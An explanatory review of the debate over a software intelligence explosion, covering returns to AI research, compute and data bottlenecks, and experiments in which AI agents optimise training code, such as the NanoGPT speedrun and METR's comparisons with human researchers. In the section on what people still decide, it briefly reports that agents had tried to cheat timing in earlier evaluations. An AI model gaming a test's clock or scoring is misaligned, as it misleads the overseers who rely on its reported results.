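Hanson reasons from the longest record available. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he counted four times when a much faster mode of growth began: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He thought another might already be overdue. The transition would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month, instead of roughly every fifteen years. Hanson calls this approach the outside view and trusts it more than a detailed story about AI, because he thinks people who reason from details forget how quickly their errors accumulate.

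Yudkowsky mainly answers, as he does in his case for an explosion, that people could never reinvest their gains in their own brains. He compares the growth record to the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which economists had found to be stable while the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank tried to exploit the trade-off, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of a trend if those causes are about to change. A trend that human brains produced may likewise fail once the brains improve.

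Yudkowsky adds that everyone who uses the outside view gets a different answer. Kurzweil extended Moore's law, Hanson extended the growth modes, and one online critic grouped the idea with other beliefs in a coming new world, none of which have come true. Four transitions are also little evidence for predicting a doubling time to within a factor of four.

They also disagreed about what AI would add. Hanson modeled an economy of copied human minds, in which the number of workers can grow very quickly but their quality stays the same. Yudkowsky expected more from faster, larger and especially better-designed minds, since no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Hanson replied that his model was a simple one and that he didn't think the effects it left out were negligible.

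The point about brains is a good reason not to treat past growth as an upper limit, but it is weaker evidence of an explosion. It identifies a feedback loop that people lacked, though β could still be high enough to outweigh that loop. People could also reinvest in themselves to some extent, through schools, writing and computers, yet economic growth in recent decades has still been roughly exponential.

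World population shows how extrapolating an accelerating trend can mislead. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model in which it became infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

For much of history, more people had more ideas and better farming fed more people, a loop much like the one in AI research. The loop weakened mainly because richer parents chose to have fewer children, even though new ideas kept coming. AI companies would have no such reason to stop making more AI workers. But the forecasters of 1960 did not foresee which part of the loop would fail, and AI research also depends on things that could run short while ideas are still plentiful, such as investment and computing power for experiments.

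### Thorstad's case and the replies to it

Thorstad uses much of this evidence to argue against the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. He expects rising difficulty, bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth, and he doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

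The comparison with transistors is effective against equating intelligence with hardware. It is weaker against models that use *A* and the amount of research AI can do, because these models don't require a measure of how many times as intelligent a computer has become. Thorstad's better argument is that evidence from one period cannot show that growth will last. He notes that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The same objection applies to the high returns in chips and the steady growth of brains. It also applies to the sceptics' cases, since drug research in the 2000s may not resemble a field as young as AI.

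Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They defend both, but argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, judging the most extreme take-offs highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. This middle position seems a fair response to Thorstad, who argues against a hypothesis that requires growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. Growth that slows with every doubling can still be very fast for a few years, as in the earlier example with 100 times the research labour.

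Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned its assumption that doubling the computing power available to AI researchers doubles their research effort. One objected that language models, as in chess, need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of a researcher would work on different tasks, instead of all trying to improve at one task. He imagined a company duplicating Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that the copies might do more than the same number of new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few Avas would help, but expected a company staffed entirely by them to share all her blind spots. Historical cases can't settle this disagreement, because no earlier industry could copy its researchers.

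## Measured returns to AI software research and the role of computing power

The most relevant evidence on the return to research (*r*) comes from AI software itself. When research effort grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency (*A*) eventually grows *r* times as fast, so researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles once a year and *A* doubles twice, *r* is 2.

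Effort is awkward to measure because it combines people and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for OpenAI from late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. Weighting compute by its share of the research budget, roughly two-thirds, gives growth in total effort of about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed *A* grew threefold a year. Effort therefore doubled 1.66 times a year and *A* 1.58 times, which makes *r* about 0.95.

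Cunningham and colleagues reached almost the same result in September 2026. They assumed that *A* and research effort both triple every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. With this value, they estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point gain on a capability index made research 15 per cent more productive. Both results are so close to the threshold of 1 that a small error in either growth rate would change the conclusion.

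They also describe research with growing compute, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration the chips stay fixed and only the AI workforce grows. If labour has a third of the weight, doubling the workforce raises total effort by 26 per cent instead of 100 per cent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide *r* by three for this case. The table applies their figures for effort to different growth rates of *A*.

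| Growth of *A* per year | *r* with growing compute | *r* with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Raising *A*'s annual growth from threefold to tenfold takes *r* well past the threshold if compute is also growing. If compute is fixed, *A* would have to grow about 32-fold a year for *r* to reach the threshold.

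### How fast efficiency has grown

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. A later recalculation gave a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the results of many tests on one scale, and its three methods gave central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviewed the published estimates and put the figure at about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, a range that covers every row of the table.

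The range is so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. One common method is to pick a level of ability and track how much less compute newer models need to reach it. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million.

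Statistical models avoid such outliers but require their own assumptions. The 2024 model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, which is false. One critic calculated that correcting for this might reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The two growth rates also have to cover the same period. Epoch AI thinks its tenfold figure should raise older estimates of *r* several-fold, but acknowledges that progress may have sped up only recently. If so, combining the new rate for *A* with older figures for effort would make the estimate of *r* too high.

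### Estimates from other kinds of software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) looked beyond language models in *Estimating Idea Production*. For four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. They started with a deliberately wide range for *r*, from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using the improvement rates and author counts.

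| Software | *A* doubled every | Period | Median *r* | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the estimate for SAT solvers has a range entirely above 1, and it has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling from a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

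The data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, were much better, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. The best fit gave an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the two growth rates, 55 per cent a year for efficiency and 23 per cent for testing, would have given 2.4. That ratio is reliable only after both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, and Stockfish's efficiency had jumped in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. The estimates for language models use the same ratio, so they could be wrong by a similar factor.

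The choice of whose effort to count matters just as much. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it. The staff of a few AI companies has probably grown much faster than the wider community whose ideas they use, so counting only company staff makes *r* look too low. When Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language models instead, their central estimate of *r* rose above 1 and exceeded their estimate for computer vision.

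In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Eth and Davidson started from the vision estimate of 1.4. That estimate covers only training efficiency, so they allowed for up to a doubling from improvements made after training and perhaps another doubling from new abilities. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are reasonable guesses, but neither is based on a measurement.

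### Whether past progress came from people or compute

All of these estimates come from periods when computers were improving quickly. Researchers with more compute can run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the added compute. If so, adding AI workers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

The two causes are hard to separate statistically when both grow exponentially. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues had used to argue that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from that of rising difficulty. The data could not rule out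 that extra researchers had no effect.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed compute might not hold AI researchers back for long. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A large AI workforce could also choose its experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop a test as soon as the result is clear.

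When better software lets experiments use less compute, the benefit depends on what researchers need to test. Suppose *A* doubles. A laboratory that experiments on models of fixed ability can run twice as many tests, so its experiments grow along with its AI workforce and there is no reason to divide *r* by three. But the laboratory may also use the better software to train a more capable leading model with the same compute as before. If its experiments have to use models similar to that one, each experiment still needs as much compute as before, and the number of experiments stays the same.

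Even a shortage of experiments might allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an economic formula in which unlimited superhuman labour would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At that pace, a doubling that took nine months would take nine days. The ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour and compute start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 32, close to Forethought's figure. At 0.91 the ceiling is about 1,000, and at 0.67 it is only 4.

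### Two answers from the same laboratory data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They reasoned that if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company will raise its ratio of compute to staff a lot if it can easily replace people with compute, and very little if it can't. The elasticity is the percentage change in that ratio.

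In their model, an elasticity above 1 means that a growing AI workforce can make up for fixed compute, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1. Below 1, compute eventually limits total effort however many AI workers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if discoveries became easier over time, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that is unlikely. (Ho and Whitfill's division by three assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.)

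Their data consist of 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity was 2.58 when they treated compute as the input to research, but −0.10 when they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

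The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and companies use ten times as much compute to train their largest models, while spending a larger share of their budgets on compute. An experiment at the largest scale then costs five times as much. If the relevant input is raw compute, companies are switching to something that has become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace people. If the relevant input is large experiments, they are spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

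One check favours the second analysis. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the second analysis has worse data. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments for every company in every year, although the analysis is meant to measure how that number responds to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

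The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. A wrong ratio would not affect their result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

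Whitfill and Wu obtained similar results when they excluded the 2024 data or used only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first analysis gave 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively unchanged, but an explosion is unlikely in their model when the value is below 1. The data are therefore too weak to establish which of the two analyses is right, and the more optimistic one is less secure than its headline figure suggests.

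### Improvements that need large models

Compute could also matter apart from its use in experiments, because some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an estimate that *A* had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested saved a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings, because their effects partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for untested improvements included, the total was below 100.

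They then trained LSTMs, a standard design for language before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a saving of 352 times for the early transformer. A better balance between model size and quantity of data multiplies the saving by 3.7, and all the other improvements together multiply it by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360 times. Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

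An algorithm's advantage can depend on how much compute is used, which complicates any estimate of *r*. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies trained larger models, with compute for notable models rising about fourfold a year. *A* would therefore have appeared to improve every year even if nobody had discovered anything new. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a company keeps using the same modern design with ever more compute. Its efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but does not change relative to an ordinary transformer. Models of an explosion usually separate compute from software more sharply. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, attributes half of recent progress to each.

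If compute stopped growing, the gains from using old discoveries at larger scale would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by *A*, but any *A* beyond the amount of compute is wasted. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling *A* alone leaves it at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms but have to wait for more chips before those algorithms raised capability. Tadepalli's conditions for acceleration might not be enough in this case, because the model omits shortages of training and experimental compute.

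Real research is probably less restricted than that. Companies already have a great deal of compute, so they could benefit immediately from a new design that works best at large scale. AI could still find a successor to the transformer, even though fixed compute rules out further gains from scaling the transformer up.

Small experiments could miss an improvement whose benefit grows with scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times as large. If that trend also held for smaller runs, the transformer would have shown no advantage at 10^13 operations. A laboratory that tested designs only at that size might have rejected one of the most important ideas of the decade. OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance is only partly reassuring, because predicting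 how a familiar design will behave at large scale is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one that will overtake it. Researchers can compare trends across several small sizes, but this works only if the trends continue at larger sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues rely on the same assumption. Their LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and they extrapolated to about 10^22. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier looked for this kind of scale effect in published results and found almost none. Gundlach and colleagues' direct comparison is more convincing than a statistical fit to models that differ in many ways at once, but it covers only one major design change. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes the questions that past data can answer from the one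 people mainly care about, whether future software could improve rapidly with constant compute.

According to Epoch AI, the faster estimates of *A* make an explosion more likely, while the scale effect makes it less likely. The review concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, although he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at perhaps 15 per cent.

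### Data as a source of progress and a limit

Scale can't explain everything, since models improved considerably in the year before that review without much growth in training compute. Beren Millidge, who works in the field, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. The biggest recent exceptions he names are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and an extra stage called mid-training, and he says both depend on having the right data.

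An experiment published in September 2026 supports him on pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measure the gains from newer model designs and newer data separately. The designs run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The older data are web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newer data come from across the internet, filtered by software to keep the pages most likely to help. Most of the improvement came from data, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

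This is compatible with the LSTM results. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison begins after the one design change that Gundlach and colleagues found to make a very large difference. They too found that later changes to the transformer made little difference. But they cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, so better web data may not be enough to explain the fastest estimates of *A*.

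Data that other models produce could explain more. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if the compute used to train the larger model is left out. Distillation could give a laboratory a larger AI workforce, because small models need less compute to run, but it would not by itself make the best models more capable.

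Whether data would limit self-improvement depends on who can produce it. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. To the extent that this money pays for human expertise, faster AI researchers would still have to wait for people to produce the data. Ho and Whitfill therefore say that an explosion would look less likely if most progress turned out to come from better data.

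But AI could take over some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web pages to be a one-time gain, and see more room for automation in the data that companies use after pretraining. AI systems could help design practice tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI suggests that better practice tasks might drive an explosion without more training compute, although their benefits could also depend on scale. Since automatic marking works best for programming and mathematics, any such acceleration might at first be concentrated in those fields.

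### Experiments that could settle the question

More years of the same data would not resolve these disagreements, because *A*, staff and compute would probably keep rising together. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones equation can describe a sudden, very large increase in the number of AI researchers. Economists developed it for economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, which implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, without waiting for experiments to finish.

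They therefore propose three kinds of experiment. The first would measure how much software progress comes from data. The second would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Researchers have partly carried out two of these. Patel and Han's comparison covers the first for pretraining, but not for the increasingly important later stages of training. Gundlach and colleagues' work on the LSTM and the transformer covers the third, but only for small models. Doing the third with the largest models would take as much compute as a leading company's training run, which few organisations can afford.

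The second experiment would be the most informative about fixed compute, but no one appears to have published an experiment of this kind. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed random budgets of labour and compute among the evidence they would like AI companies to provide, and noted that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would point to a bottleneck. But most managers have never worked under these conditions, so their answers would be guesses.

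One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal thought it would be better to study the tasks AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing them. That would help show when AI could replace researchers, but not how much a million AI researchers would achieve on a fixed number of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI agents instead of people in the randomised experiment. This would cost less and avoid the differences in skill between human researchers and the learning that occurs from one attempt to the next. A company could give identical copies of an agent the same research problem, vary the number of copies and the compute available for experiments, and measure how much more efficient the resulting models were. The result would apply only to that agent and that problem. A more capable agent might make better use of the same compute, so the company would have to repeat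 the test with each new model.

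## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI

Researchers have let AI agents work unsupervised for days on code that trains AI models. Several of these trials recorded an agent's progress as it worked, which shows whether it kept making gains. None randomly varied the budget, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent a program that trains a small language model to about the level of GPT-2. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent had a single chip and about five minutes for each training run. Over two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, though he did not think they amounted to novel research. The changes did not make the agent better at research, because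 it ran on a different and much larger model than the one it was improving.

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) comes closer to a self-improvement loop, because it runs on Gemini models and has improved the code that trains Gemini. It made one important piece of that code 23 per cent faster, and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute. But if that piece of code took up 5 per cent of training time, then by Amdahl's law the speed-up would shorten training by only about 1 per cent. That would do little to help the next Gemini find further speed-ups.

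### Days of work on one problem

The fullest records come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. AI was of little use at first. Zhao found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that leading models struggled to reproduce improvements people had already made, even with detailed hints.

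That had changed by May 2026. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The company let two agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, change the optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model after each step) and a few settings. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time.

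The best public record was 3,225 steps when the trial began, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, an archive of the agents' work. Both agents got below 3,035 by the second version of the experiment. In the third, Opus reached 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating a human record of 2,990. Progress slowed but continued, with the agents cutting about 190 steps by the second version and about another hundred in the third.

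Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 later runs by 18 models on the same kind of task. Each run had eight chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, and the longest lasted almost nine days. The models started from 3,290 steps, 690 more than the human record of 2,600 at the time. The table gives the best run for each of five models.

| Model | Steps removed in first 24 hours | Steps removed afterwards | Length of run |
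|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 50 | 0 | 1.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 days |

All five made their fastest progress on the first day, but they slowed down at very different rates. Kimi K2.7 stopped improving. Opus 4.8 went from removing 110 steps a day to about 80, and Fable 5 from 280 to fewer than 40. Fable 5 needed nearly eight more days to remove as many steps as it had on the first day. If every further ninefold increase in working time removed that many steps again, it would reach the human record after about 23 days. These results are the best of several attempts, so a typical run would do worse.

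The result also depends a good deal on the set-up. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps in this comparison, worse than the public record at the start of the May trial, in which the same model reached 2,950. It had about a day and 185 experiments this time. In May it had a share of 10,000 experiments, and the agents also seem to have known about human records as they worked. The software around the model matters too. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in 3.6 days with one set of tools and 2,974 in 5.1 days with another. A single flattening curve is therefore weak evidence about the most a model could do.

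### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain why an agent slows down by comparing it to a robot that picks apples alongside a person. Each apple represents a possible improvement. The robot is cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches, while the person is slower and can reach the whole tree.

Suppose there are 1,000 apples, and the robot can reach 300 of them. For every $1,000 spent on it, the robot picks half of the apples still within its reach. People pick half of all the apples left, high or low, for every $10,000 spent on them.

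| Total spent | Apples picked by robot alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 150 | 67 |
| $2,000 | 225 | 129 |
| $5,000 | 291 | 293 |
| $10,000 | just under 300 | 500 |
| $20,000 | just under 300 | 750 |

The robot is well ahead at first, and people overtake it at just under $5,000. In general, let *q* be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let *M* be the number of halvings that spending on the robot pays for, and *H* the number that spending on people pays for. The share of apples left on the tree is then:

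*q* × 2^(−*M*−*H*) + (1 − *q*) × 2^(−*H*)

The first term covers the low branches, where both are picking, and the second covers the high ones, where only people are. However large *M* becomes, the second term does not shrink. (Cunningham and Shetty use a different base for the powers, which changes only the units.)

Robot labour therefore doesn't add up the way human labour does. A $5,000 run of the robot is worth about $5,000 of human work, but a second run picks only nine more apples, so the two runs together are worth about $5,140 of human work. The cheapest plan is to spend the first $1,950 or so on the robot and the rest on people. After that, people pick the same share of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the robot, so the robot advances research once but doesn't change its later pace.

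A taller robot that could reach 500 apples would allow further progress. Progress would then come in jumps, one for each new model, although frequent releases could make the overall curve fairly smooth.

This differs from the Jones equation, which describes the state of research with one number, algorithmic efficiency (*A*). Suppose two laboratories have each picked 300 apples. In the first, people picked evenly from the whole tree, so 210 low apples remain for a robot to find. In the second, a robot picked all the low apples and would find no more. Both laboratories have the same *A*, but only the first would gain from running the robot.

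Human and AI contributions to the speedrun broadly fit this pattern. Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the contest, cut training time by 21 per cent, and companies later used it for models thousands of times as large. Two contributions from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by calling faster library functions and combining operations on the chip. AI has had larger successes elsewhere. TTT-Discover, an AI system, beat the best human version of a program used in protein-structure prediction by more than 15 per cent. The engineers who set the problem thought its strategy was similar to that of the best people but was better executed.

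The model leaves out that AI also helps people find improvements faster, and that a shortage of chips for experiments can slow both people and AI. It also leaves out that a human discovery may create new easy improvements, since a new optimiser comes with new settings to adjust. An agent that had stalled could then start making progress again without becoming more capable.

### AI and people at equal budgets

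In July 2026, METR used the main version of the speedrun to test for what it called an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

The human figures in the comparison came from interviews with two prolific contestants and from an AI model's estimates of how long past contributions had taken. These suggested that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models each had five days and up to $10,000, including the cost of chips. They started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds.

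GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 found a real improvement of about 1 per cent and had an expenditure horizon of about $2,300. For Opus 4.8, the figures were about 1.5 per cent and about $3,300.

These figures also imply that Opus 4.8's gains flattened after about $3,300. At the human rate of $2,500 for each 1 per cent, a horizon of $3,300 means that Opus 4.8 had by then gained about 1.3 of its eventual 1.5 per cent. The remaining $6,700 added only about 0.2 per cent. At that same human rate, people would have gained about another 2.7 per cent for the same money, and about 4 per cent for the full $10,000.

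The horizons are rough because the human cost is uncertain. If a 1 per cent gain costs people $1,000, the horizons fall to between $100 and $200. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 for GPT-5.5 and $14,400 for Opus 4.8. The $2,500 estimate probably understates the human cost, since it omits most of the time people spent thinking between attempts and all of the published research they drew on. The agents also wasted money. Experiments took up 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets, so a better set-up would have been cheaper, although METR doubted that it would have raised the total gain.

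The shape of the human curve is more surprising than its height. Early contestants could borrow known techniques, and each 1 per cent cut in training time cost them about $200. Once those techniques ran out, the cost rose more than tenfold, to about $2,500, but it then stayed there while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, a constant cost per percentage gain means that β is about zero. METR doubted that this would hold over a wider range, and a single halving of training time is limited evidence.

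Even so, the comparison weakens the claim that the problem alone determines how quickly returns diminish. People and agents worked on the same code, but the agents' returns collapsed after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people's had held steady over the previous year. This suggests that the rate depends partly on who is looking for improvements. In July that favoured the sceptics, because returns declined more steeply for AI than for the engineers, but it also means that they might decline more slowly for a more capable AI.

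The range of tasks that agents can do well appears to be growing. On older tests, such as a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, AI also led at small budgets and people at large ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks.

Models do less well on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that did at least as well as people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon and could replace them on that task. That has not happened across AI research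 as a whole, where people are still central, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### What people still decide

In all these experiments, people fixed most of the loop in advance. The speedrun's rules set the training data, the chips and the quality a model must reach. The agents could not change the program that scored them, and METR kept control of the clock because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions. The agents also did not change their own underlying models.

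This is typical of research on self-improvement. The survey of 1,250 papers sorts systems by what they improve (their answers, their training, how they judge results, or the research process itself) and by how much people remain involved. Bounded self-improvement, which eventually stabilizes and which people can evaluate, is already common in industry. Open-ended self-improvement remained limited in every respect the survey measured. The causes included shortages of compute, the need for external checks, and the tendency of models to lose quality and variety when they learn from their own output.

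The survey found the strongest self-improvement where a reliable program could check the results, as with formal proofs, and the weakest where a system evaluated its own work. Reliable checks matter in the speedrun because training times vary slightly by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by luck. METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times to filter these out. Some of the remaining gains were real but useless outside the contest, such as those from stopping training as soon as the model happened to reach the target.

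The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was good enough to adopt. In Burtsev's model, these would be surviving shares of 0.6 and 0.5. With the feedback gain of 0.8 and hardening rate of 0.5 from the earlier example, a share of 0.6 gives a reproduction number of 0.96, compared with 1.6 if everything survived. Better checking stops a laboratory from building on false gains, though it doesn't by itself raise the share.

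Checking results is also easier to automate than choosing what to work on. The contestants' target was simple enough to state in one sentence, and people had decided it was worth pursuing before any agent began.

### When one model stalls and when a series of models stalls

Every robot in the apple-picking model stalls, even in a runaway process. Whether the process crosses the threshold depends on how much the apples each robot has picked add to the height of the next robot. A curve that flattens for one AI model therefore does not show that self-improvement would fade.

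Suppose a robot has just picked 100 new apples, and each apple makes its successor 0.3 centimetres taller, so the successor can reach 30 centimetres higher. If the tree has four apples per centimetre of height, the successor picks 120 new apples and the robot after that picks 144. If the tree has only three per centimetre, they pick 90 and 81. In both cases, anyone watching a single robot would see it pick a burst of apples and then stop.

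Each apple leads to 1.2 more in the first case and 0.9 in the second. These numbers correspond to Yudkowsky's multiplication factor (*k*), with apples in place of neutrons. Cunningham and Shetty find that robots can sustain their own progress only where apples are dense enough to keep the factor above 1. For AI progress to sustain itself, each doubling in the length of task an AI can do would have to bring about more than one doubling in the next generation. The density of apples could vary with height, so progress might run away through the middle of the tree and fade near the top.

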